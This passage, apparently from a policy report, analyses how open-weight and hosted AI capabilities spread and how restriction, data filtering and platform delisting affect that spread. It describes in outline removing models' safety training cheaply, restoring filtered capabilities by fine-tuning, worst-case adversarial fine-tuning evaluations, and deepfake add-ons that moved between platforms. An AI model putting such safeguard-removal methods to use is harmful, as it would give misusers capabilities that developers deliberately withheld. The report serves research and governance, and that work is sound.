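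Derivatives are a better guide to which large developers are hubs. The Summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, which was 2.6 times Meta's total. Google had 82,506. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the Fall report.

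These totals depend a lot on what counts as a derivative. The Spring report gave Qwen either 113,000 or more than 200,000, where the higher number includes every model with Qwen in its tags. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Qwen is a very large hub by any of these counts, but saying it has "twice as many" derivatives as a rival means little unless both are counted the same way.

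The open-weight network also crosses borders easily. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, while others were compressed or converted to suit particular chips. Hugging Face found in the spring that people still tend to use models from their own region most. But Chinese and American developers have far too many links for any one of them to be a rare shortcut.

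### Accounts that make large models smaller

Many of the most capable open-weight models are too big to run on an ordinary computer when their developers release them. Someone other than the developer usually compresses them and converts them to a format that home software can read. The most common format is GGUF, which is used by llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own machine. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen's own account had published 54.

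Unsloth is one of the best-known accounts of this kind. It posts compressed copies of other developers' models and versions prepared for further training. The Summer report ranked it as the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform, behind Qwen and Google and apparently ahead of Meta. A study of only the companies that train models from scratch would therefore miss one of the largest hubs in the network.

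These accounts widen effective access, as compression did for Heron, but only up to a point. The largest models that llama.cpp supports have roughly 2.8 trillion weights and would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight.

Compressors are often the last link before the user. Laufer and colleagues found that compressed models were much less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants. Unsloth is partly an exception, because it also posts files for other developers to build on.

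Download history suggests that intermediaries have become more important. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, combines Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 with information about each model and who made it. Unlike Laufer and colleagues' snapshot of which models descended from which, this data shows whose models people downloaded at different times. Industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025. Over the same period, independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%, and at times it was over half.

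The network is concentrated, but the organisations and people at its centre have changed. In 2021 a government that wanted to influence what people downloaded could have approached a few companies. By 2025 it would also have needed to reach individuals and small groups, some of whom post under a username.

Longpre and colleagues also found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of small models, but a minority are now of very large ones. Hugging Face attributes the rise in the average largely to compression and to designs that use only some of a model's weights at a time.

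### Safety-removed models

The models of most concern are a small part of the network. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards, out of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face at the time. The top 5% of the accounts that provided them received over 60% of the downloads, and the top 20 (presumably 20%) received nearly 86%.

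This concentration is high, though probably lower than on the platform as a whole, where 50 accounts have about 80% of downloads. A platform might have a manageable number of accounts to act against, but removing the top 5% would still have left up to 40% of the downloads.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, counted over 6,000 examples of one type of safety-removed model in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The total number of public models on Hugging Face grew more slowly, nearly doubling in 2025 and rising by about a fifth in the first seven months of 2026. Changes in labelling may explain part of the tenfold increase, since people often find these models by their names and tags. Someone who compresses a safety-removed model to several sizes may also create several entries, so 6,000 models don't represent 6,000 separate efforts to remove safeguards.

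Neither count measures dangerous capability. A weak model with its safeguards removed will answer any question, but its answers may not contain anything very harmful. Estimating the danger would require knowing which original models these derivatives came from, what the originals could do, and how many people downloaded each derivative.

### Hosted models and their resellers

A few developers run the most capable hosted models. They sell access both directly and through deployers, resellers and the cloud platforms of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most users are at the end of these supply chains and are connected only to their supplier.

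Because none of these links passes on a copy of the weights, a developer that cuts off a reseller also cuts off the reseller's customers, unless they can find another supplier. But each intermediary makes it harder for the developer to see who is using its model. A developer may know that a request came from a company's software without knowing which of that company's customers made it. The users of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found are even harder to trace.

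Public information about hosted use comes largely from intermediaries, each of which sees only its own traffic. On OpenRouter, a reseller that lets programmers choose among many models, the six most popular models in mid-2026 were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh, according to 龙玥 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, open-weight models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June. Customers of both services can switch models easily and many watch the price closely, so their choices are poor evidence of what hundreds of millions of people use through a chatbot or at work.

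The open-weight share still matters because any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model. Z.AI cannot stop other companies from offering GLM-5.2, so a user turned away by one host can try another. Access to a hosted closed model depends on its developer and the partners it has chosen. OpenAI, for example, can withdraw its own hosted models from a customer.

### What the maps leave out

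The family trees include only the parents that people declared. About one in ten of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied were listed as fine-tuned from a named parent. Many of the others are probably originals, experiments or other kinds of derivative, but some must have undeclared parents. People who break a licence or remove safeguards have a reason not to name the parent. Horwitz and colleagues propose inferring missing links from how developers usually train models, which might recover some of these.

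Laufer and colleagues also count each size of a model as a separate family if the developer released it as an original. Their map shows the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights as unrelated, although Alibaba made both. This makes the families look smaller than they are, and Alibaba look like less of a hub.

Distillation is a more serious omission. The map has links for fine-tuning, added components, compression and mergers, but none for training one model on another's answers. In the invented case of Heron, the 15-gigabyte file that reached the hobbyist got its information about software flaws from Heron. The map would show it as a descendant of whatever small model its maker had started with, or as having no parent. The same is true of a model trained on a hosted system's answers. Someone tracing a dangerous capability through these trees could easily follow the wrong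 line of descent.

Download counts don't show how many people obtained a model or how many of them passed it on, and the theory of spread on networks requires both numbers. A download is just a retrieval of files, so an automated testing system may add thousands of downloads by fetching the same model repeatedly. Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the counts for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to a million customers. The public counts don't identify who downloaded each model. So far the best substitute for the missing numbers is the number of declared derivatives, which only captures people who made something new and posted it.

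Finally, people also share models outside Hugging Face, on ModelScope (a similar site run by Alibaba), on file-sharing networks and between private computers. None of these records show stolen files or engineers who change jobs. Most of these gaps hide links, so the real network almost certainly has more routes than the maps show. An account that looks like a model's only route to a group of users may be one of several.

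## How is copying a capability unlike catching a disease?

Goffman and Newill applied the mathematics of epidemics to the transmission of ideas in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory* (1964), and in *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967) they proposed that the same theory could describe any process in which information passes through a population. The statisticians Daley and Kendall had already replied to the first paper in *Epidemics and Rumours*. They agreed that the same techniques apply but warned that the results may differ, because much depends on what makes the spread start and stop. For example, a patient recovers after a time no matter whom they meet, whereas someone may stop repeating a rumour because everyone they tell has already heard it.

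AI capabilities differ from diseases in more ways than rumours do. Some of these differences affect how far a capability spreads, and others affect how much harm the spread does.

### Nobody recovers from a download

A health service can end an outbreak by isolating patients until they recover. People who download a model's weights can keep them indefinitely, so the weights spread as in the susceptible-infected (SI) model of epidemics, which has no threshold below which the spread dies out. Cutting the rate of sharing by 90% makes the same spread take ten times as long, which could be very useful but doesn't contain it.

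Hosted models are closer to the SIS model, because a provider can close a customer's account and the customer can open another. The SIS model does have a threshold, so a provider that closes accounts fast enough could in principle end a chain of resale. The provider can also fix a flaw for all its users at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't be sure anyone will install an update.

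Meta's first Llama model is a well-documented example of a developer trying to get its weights back. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and let researchers and officials apply for the weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the leak to 3 March, a week later. According to CyberScoop, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly as torrents. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

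Meta had Hugging Face take down some copies within days. Meta (2023) then sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a page offering a program that downloaded the weights. People had copied the page so often that GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories. The notice did not affect the torrents or the copies on people's own disks.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They asked what Meta had done to track it. Six weeks later, in July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Meta then had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the old model, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a determined company could suppress a leak.

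A capability can become less dangerous even if everyone keeps their copy. Hardly anyone looking for a dangerous capability today would choose the 2023 LLaMA model. How fast the danger fades depends partly on the target. As companies fix their software, a model that finds only the easier flaws becomes less useful to attackers. Human bodies change much more slowly, so advice on making a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades.

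### One posting can reach everyone

A person with measles infects only people they come near, but a person who posts a file publicly can reach everyone who finds the page, even if no one who downloads it passes it on. For example, *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on racist posts. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was removed. All those copies came from a single source, and the typical downloader probably shared none, so the average number of new copies per holder would describe neither the source nor the typical downloader.

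Marketing has a standard model that keeps the two routes apart. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. Applied to a capability, it is:

dI/dt = (p + qI)(1 − I)

Here I is the share of potential holders who have the capability, and 1 − I is the share who don't have it yet. The coefficient p is the rate at which people get it regardless of how many others have it, and q measures how much existing holders add to that rate. With p at zero, the model reduces to the SI model. If q is zero, nobody gets the capability from another holder, so the spread isn't contagious.

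Downloads from a public page count toward p. When p is large compared with q, the spread is fastest on the first day and then slows, whereas an epidemic starts slowly. Hugging Face's finding that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release fits this pattern.

Measures that stop users from sharing with one another reduce q, but they do little to slow the spread of a model on a public page, because users get it from the page. Restricting the best-connected downloaders would fail for the same reason. The platform can reduce p by removing the page, at least until somebody posts the file again.

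### Capabilities appear again without contact

Developers sometimes work out for themselves how to build what another developer has built, whereas people catch measles only through exposure to the virus. p should also include this kind of spread, which continues even if every holder keeps its copy secret.

Suppose governments stop all copying, so that q = 0, and each developer without the capability produces it independently at a constant rate of p = 0.05 per year. The equation becomes dI/dt = p(1 − I). Starting from zero, its solution is I = 1 − e^(−pt), where t is the number of years. After ten years, 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, of developers have the capability. The table compares this with a case in which copying continues and q = 0.4.

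| Years | With copying (p = 0.05, q = 0.4) | Without copying (p = 0.05, q = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 49% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 63% |

Stopping all copying makes a large difference here, but the difference takes time to appear. In the first two years, most of the spread comes from independent work whether or not copying is stopped. The difference is largest at around ten years and then shrinks.

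The value of p is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it for a dangerous AI capability. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives average values for ordinary products of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. The answer depends heavily on p. Without copying, 26% of developers would have the capability after ten years if p were 0.03, but only 1% would if p were 0.001.

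The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest of these rates, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 five years from now to finish in the same amount of time. If p starts at 0.01 and grows by 50% each year, 75% of developers have the capability after ten years, compared with 10% if p stays at 0.01.

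Even when p is low for each developer, a second developer can reach the capability quickly. At p = 0.05, a particular developer takes 20 years on average, but the fastest of 40 such developers takes six months on average. Rethink Priorities similarly estimated that if OpenAI had not published its research, someone else would probably have taken about six months to build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

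The period after OpenAI did publish is a less pure case. Cottier found nine models similar to GPT-3 that developers had built before Meta finished its replication, by making small changes to existing methods. None of the nine had widely available weights, so the capability had spread to several developers without any of them downloading it. But they could read OpenAI's paper, and Cottier thought publicity about GPT-3 had sped them up more than anything else. In the Bass equation, this publicity would go into p, because one announcement can reach every developer, however few of them have the capability.

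Reducing p means restricting what developers need to build the capability, or what they know about it. Chips are easier to control than knowledge, and Cottier considered computing power the best input to focus on. Someone who plans to contain a capability only by guarding the weights should at least estimate how long the next developer will take to build it.

### People go looking for it

Most people try to avoid infection, and during a serious outbreak they see less of one another. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) noted in *The power of a good idea* that people often do the opposite with ideas, seeking out those who have a useful one and writing it down so that it will last. News of a powerful AI model thus tends to increase the contacts that spread it.

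The calculations about immunisation assume that a link stays cut. If users can find new links, the effect of a restriction depends on how many do. Suppose a restriction cuts 80% of the links through which people obtain a certain model. Casual users replace a quarter of the links they lose, so they end up with 40% of their original number. Determined users replace 95% of theirs, so they end up with 96% of their original number. The total number of users might fall sharply, making the restriction look successful, even though hardly any determined users had lost access.

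Removing LLaMA from Hugging Face and GitHub probably had this kind of effect. Someone who was only curious might have given up after finding a dead link, but anyone willing to learn how to use a torrent could still get the model.

### A copy without the skill to use it

An infected person needs no training to be ill, but a copy of a model does not by itself give its holder effective access to the capability. The number of copies could therefore grow greatly while the number of people able to use the capability hardly changed.

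Skill is often the hardest to obtain of the things that effective access requires. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from one another and can't fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on knowledge of this kind. They suggested that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons might in effect be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover part of the craft. Unlike a file on a disk, tacit knowledge therefore has something like a recovery rate, because people retire or get out of practice.

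In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly drew on state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to argue that money, materials and written instructions were often not enough to produce biological weapons. Scientists also had to work together for long enough to get the procedures working, and secrecy and poor management could prevent this.

*Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open-weight models by the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that such weapons also require laboratory equipment. Restricting laboratory materials could therefore be more effective than restricting models, particularly once the models are public.

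Unlike a set of blueprints, a model's weights contain much of what the developer learned by trial and error. Someone who buys a nuclear bomb design must still learn to work with plutonium, but someone who downloads a model that can attack computer networks may only need to start it, since the model does much of the skilled work. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger barrier to building such a model than to using it.

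A model may also make up for some of what its user lacks. Unlike a manual, it can answer questions at each step and look at a photograph of a failed experiment. This somewhat weakens the argument from past weapons programmes, although the user still has to do the physical work.

Changing a model takes much less effort than building one. NTIA cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2 while keeping its performance. It also quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, a model trained on DNA. Within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. A developer may leave a dangerous skill out of a model, but people who have the weights can try to add it.

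### A few users can do most of the harm

The total number of people who hold a dangerous capability can be a misleading measure of risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people have effective access to the capability, and one in 100,000 of them wants to use it to cause severe harm. The expected number of malicious holders is ten. If a restriction ends access for 90% of all holders at random, the expected number falls to one, and the chance that at least one malicious holder remains is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. To bring that chance below 5%, the restriction would have to leave only about 5,000 holders, a cut of 99.5%.

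With most diseases, a 90% cut in cases means roughly 90% less illness. Some misuse of AI works the same way. One fraudster does about a tenth as much damage as ten, so the restriction would prevent most of the fraud. The 63% figure is discouraging mainly when one person alone can cause a catastrophe and is likely to succeed.

Restriction works much better if success is unlikely. Suppose each malicious holder has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. Cutting the expected number of malicious holders from ten to one then lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 9.5% to 1.0%. This removes nearly 90% of the risk, almost as much as in the case of fraud. Cutting the number of holders is therefore probably more worthwhile for biological weapons, where most attempts would fail, than for capabilities that work for nearly anyone who tries.

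The calculation also assumes that malicious holders are as likely as anyone else to lose access. If they are more determined, a 90% cut in holders might remove only half of them, leaving five on average and a chance of over 99% that at least one remains. A provider that checks its customers might instead keep 90% of ordinary users and turn away 99% of malicious ones. The expected number of malicious holders would then fall to 0.1, and the chance of at least one to 9.5%. This would exclude far fewer people than the random restriction and leave much less risk.

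### Most holders benefit, and some are defenders

People who lose access to a useful model lose something they wanted, unlike people who avoid measles, and most of those who lose access would never have harmed anyone. If each of the million holders gains $100 from the capability, the total gain is $100 million. The ten malicious holders would have to do more than $10 million of damage each, on average, to outweigh it. A small fraud would do far less damage than that, but a single engineered epidemic could do thousands of times more.

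Even critics of open models like Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged, in their letter to Meta, that open access lets a larger community look for and fix vulnerabilities. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists arguments that releasing weights helps research, competition and transparency. NTIA adds that people outside the large developers can use open-weight models for safety research.

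Some holders of a capability protect other people as well as themselves. When a defender uses a model to find a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people who have never used the model. The closest thing in medicine may be the oral polio vaccine, whose weakened virus can pass from a vaccinated child to others and immunise them. The benefit depends on defenders finding and fixing the flaws before attackers use them.

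An epidemiologist can usually treat fewer infections as the goal, but someone trying to contain an AI capability has to ask who loses access, because a restriction could reduce the spread and still increase the harm. For example, blocking a large platform may stop a company's security team from getting a model while an attacker, who is less likely to obey the rules, finds it elsewhere.

### Where contact still matters

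The comparison with disease works best before anyone posts a model publicly. At that stage, copies pass between people who know or trust one another, and each new holder is another person who might leak the file. The senators therefore had good reason to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved for access to LLaMA. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. Who has the file and whom they might give it to matter much less after someone posts it publicly.

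Skills also continue to spread through personal contact after the methods are published. Bettencourt and colleagues studied Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. They counted the authors who used the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union in the first years after the diagrams were introduced. One of the researchers had used letters, lecture notes and interviews to reconstruct who learned from whom. Practically every adopter had repeated contact with other users before publishing with the diagrams, even though papers explaining them were available. The researchers knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the method well enough to use it from articles or textbooks alone.

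The Soviet Union offers some evidence about what happens when contact stops. The Cold War ended informal communication between Soviet and American physicists just months before the diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists adopted them later and more slowly, and reached a rate comparable to that of the other two countries only after long visits between physicists began in 1955. But the lack of contact can't explain all of the delay, which lasted several years. Lev Landau, one of the most influential Soviet physicists, disliked the diagrams and blocked discussion of them in his seminar.

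Research skills in computer science also move with people, though less completely. Scientific American describes research in Colorado on how five big ideas in the field reached new institutions in North America. Faculty hiring accounted for a little over a third of these moves, and in 81% of those cases the idea went from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Restrictions on hiring might therefore slow the spread of an idea, but they would not block the other ways ideas spread, which accounted for almost two-thirds of the moves.

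Some evidence suggests a similar pattern when companies adopt AI. Researchers collected text from more than 1.1 million company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and trained a language model to recognise which companies used AI. They used the links between websites to map a network of over 380,000 firms. Firms were more likely to use AI if others in their area or industry produced knowledge about it, if they had direct links to sources of deep expertise, or if they were well connected in the network of AI knowledge. The adopters formed a rather closed cluster, which the researchers thought would slow the technology's spread to other firms.

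These patterns don't prove that firms caught the practice from one another. A company that has already decided to use AI may look for partners who understand it, which would produce the same links. Companies may also move to cities with many AI specialists because they plan to hire them. And the study covers ordinary business use, where firms need skilled staff and a reason to change how they work. Someone who wants a model with its safeguards removed for an attack may not need a partner or advice from a neighbouring firm.

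### Epidemic models designed for ideas

People who model the spread of ideas could reasonably object that they already allow for several of these differences. The Bass model includes people who adopt without contact. Dodds and Watts, in *A generalized model of social and biological contagion*, let people remember earlier exposures and vary in how easily they adopt. Their model therefore covers complex contagion as well as simple contagion, in which each contact acts independently of the ones before, as in the models of Goffman and Newill, Daley and Kendall, and Bass.

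Bettencourt and colleagues also divided physicists into those who had not met the diagrams, those who were still learning them, those who used them, and sceptics who had rejected them. More contact with users could speed up learning. Physicists stopped using the diagrams only very slowly, for example when they retired, and new students kept joining. This model fitted the numbers better than simpler ones.

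In the best-fitting models of how Feynman diagrams spread among physicists, R0, the average number of people each adopter would pass the idea to in a population new to it, was about 18 in the United States, 75 in Japan and 19 in the Soviet Union. Epidemiologists often put R0 for measles, one of the most contagious diseases, at 12 to 18. But the diagrams didn't spread quickly from person to person. In the American fit, a physicist introduced the idea to somebody new only about once every two years, but could keep doing so for 40 years. A disease passed on that rarely would die out if people were infectious for only two weeks.

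The exact values of R0 are very uncertain. The American data cover only six years, and the researchers capped the lifetime at 40 years in their calculations. Two simpler models gave R0 values of 12 and 38 for the same data. Japan's value was consistently the highest, which is more informative than any single number. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute Japan's high value to how well its physicists had organised themselves to share new methods.

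The more flexible model also couldn't predict the outcome. Versions in which users of the diagrams eventually won fitted the early data about as well as versions in which the sceptics won. The researchers knew that the users had won, so they reported a version with that result. Someone modelling the first year of a new AI capability wouldn't know the outcome, so they couldn't choose between versions this way.

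The objection is partly right. A better epidemic model can include permanent copies, public postings, independent invention and the time it takes to learn a skill. It could also include links that people replace, if researchers measured how often they do so. But a model of spread only counts holders, and changing its equations can't produce an estimate of harm without information about what those holders want and can do.

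Comparing the spread of ideas to disease makes it easy to overlook competition between ideas. In Bettencourt and colleagues' model, a competing idea that attracts people has the same mathematical effect as vaccination, because those people are no longer available to adopt the first idea. A good hosted model with safeguards might similarly give most people less reason to download an open-weight one. It would have the least effect on the few people whose requests it refuses, who are also the most likely to look for a model with its safeguards removed.

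## Does restricting the most connected developers and platforms work?

In simulations of targeted immunisation, protecting a few hubs ended infections that survived almost any amount of random protection. The nearest equivalents to hubs in AI are the developers whose models have tens of thousands of derivatives and the platforms where most people download them. The effect of a restriction depends mainly on whether the model is already public. Before publishing a model, a developer controls every copy, and any capability it leaves out is also missing from the derivatives, at least at first. After publication, a platform can only stop offering the file for download.

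### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can try to prevent a dangerous capability by removing the training data that teaches it. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

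Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

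The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but that makes little difference to an attacker who can try many targets. Anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can instead download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that solved 85.7% in Moonshot's tests.

Immunising a highly connected person prevents all the infections that person would have passed on. But people looking for an AI capability take the best model they can get, so one developer's restraint limits them only if no other developer offers something as good.

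Moonshot had a narrower aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's model on this test instead of coming second. Judged by that aim, the cuts made a difference, though they left a very capable hacking tool on the internet.

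OpenAI had used a similar standard in 2025, when it considered how dangerous somebody else could make its open-weight model gpt-oss before deciding whether to release it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, which worked almost completely and did little harm to its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with web browsing and material from experts, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

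On average, the altered models performed worse than o3, which was then one of OpenAI's best closed models. The biology version did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests and slightly better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The hacking version barely improved, and without hints it failed every exercise on a simulated network. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level of risk, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

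Those scores come from a much weaker generation of models, but the procedure is still good, because a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish learns little about the versions people will misuse.

Both companies partly justified their releases by comparing them with models people could already use. This makes sense for a single release, since a model no better than its rivals adds little danger, but it works less well for a series. If every developer may improve on the best open model by three points, ten releases can raise the level by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

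### Putting the material back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on whatever data its developer left out, so the protection from leaving it out depends on how hard that training is.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through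 a search tool.

Ten thousand steps would take only about $50 of rented computing, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team also ran their own experiments, training models to learn the patterns in proteins while leaving viral proteins out of the data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the normal improvement at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model then cost at most about $80.

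These prices apply only to someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. Getting the data or the knowledge could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, especially if the dangerous material is hard to find.

Researchers disagree about how much filtering helps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that filtering may have given them little or no lasting protection. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported better results with a stronger method, which leaves a subject out of the training text and also actively suppresses it during training. In tests that used medical texts as a harmless stand-in, a one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up as it did after filtering alone.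 If the same ratio applied to the $50 case, the cost would rise to about $1,000, which most criminal groups could afford.

Partial data filtering seems to achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology data sets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way, and found no clear difference in biology.

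The cost of restoring a capability also has to be paid only once, because one competent team can alter a model and post the result for everyone else, as in the invented case of Heron. If restoring the capability costs $1,000 and 10,000 people download the restored version, the cost is ten cents per person. Removing a capability before release would protect better if platforms kept restored versions from circulating, so its effectiveness depends partly on how well delisting works.

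Removing capabilities also affects lawful users. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else inspects. The cuts make K3.1 Pro worse at these checks as well as at attacks, and defenders such as a hospital's IT department had no say in the decision. Some developers might avoid this problem by producing two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and offer the full version to customers it trusts, who could include defenders with early access.

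### What platforms can do afterwards

Hosting platforms, app stores and payment companies are another kind of hub. They don't make the models, but many people depend on them to find, run or sell models.

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied three hosting platforms: Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. They thought AI models were among the hardest things platforms have had to moderate, because a model can contain illegal content and is also a tool with many uses. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to find out what it does, and then sees only how it responds to the inputs they tried. Platforms had tried licences, restricted access and automated checks, among other methods. Gorwa and Veale considered all of these limited, but still saw platforms as a useful place for regulators to act.

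The law mostly requires platforms to remove content after somebody reports it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to have a procedure for reporting illegal material. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Both laws are much better suited to images than to the models that generate them. People can recognise themselves in a picture and report it, but they may never learn that a model can reproduce their face. The American removal duty also covers only the images, not the software that makes them.

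App stores have more influence over hosted models than over open-weight ones. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. According to an NBC News headline cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. A threat like this can work because xAI wants to keep its customers and can change the model for all of them at once. It would not affect someone who runs an open-weight image model at home.

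### The ban on models of real people

The best-documented case of delisting concerns add-ons for image models, usually LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptations). These are small files that change what a larger model produces, and many teach it to draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 models for generating images of identifiable people, nearly all on the platform Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 examined closely, 96% depicted women. Making such a model took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful gaming computer.

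Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but it allowed models of real people, many of which had tags or descriptions that made it obvious they were for making such images. Gorwa and Veale had described this difficulty, where a platform bans content but still hosts the tools for making it.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned the tool as well. It also removed the models of real people, whether or not their makers had intended anything sexual. The technology news site 404 Media reported that within two months users had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Anyone who had kept a copy could upload it without special skill.

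*It Takes a Forum* (2026) looked for the effect on the message board 4chan. Mentions of add-ons, models and file-sharing links rose briefly in July and August 2025, which might mean that some of the trade had moved there. The timing fits, but with a two-month delay, the rise could have other causes. In one exchange, a user explained that a well-regarded maker shared add-ons only by torrent because he was American. The maker was apparently worried about the law but kept sharing them.

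Cui and colleagues studied the same message board from late January to early March 2026, at least eight months after the ban. They collected 3,661 discussions and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made with AI, nearly 600 a day. A single archive site held 98.7% of the add-ons and other altered models that users shared on the board. Of those, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

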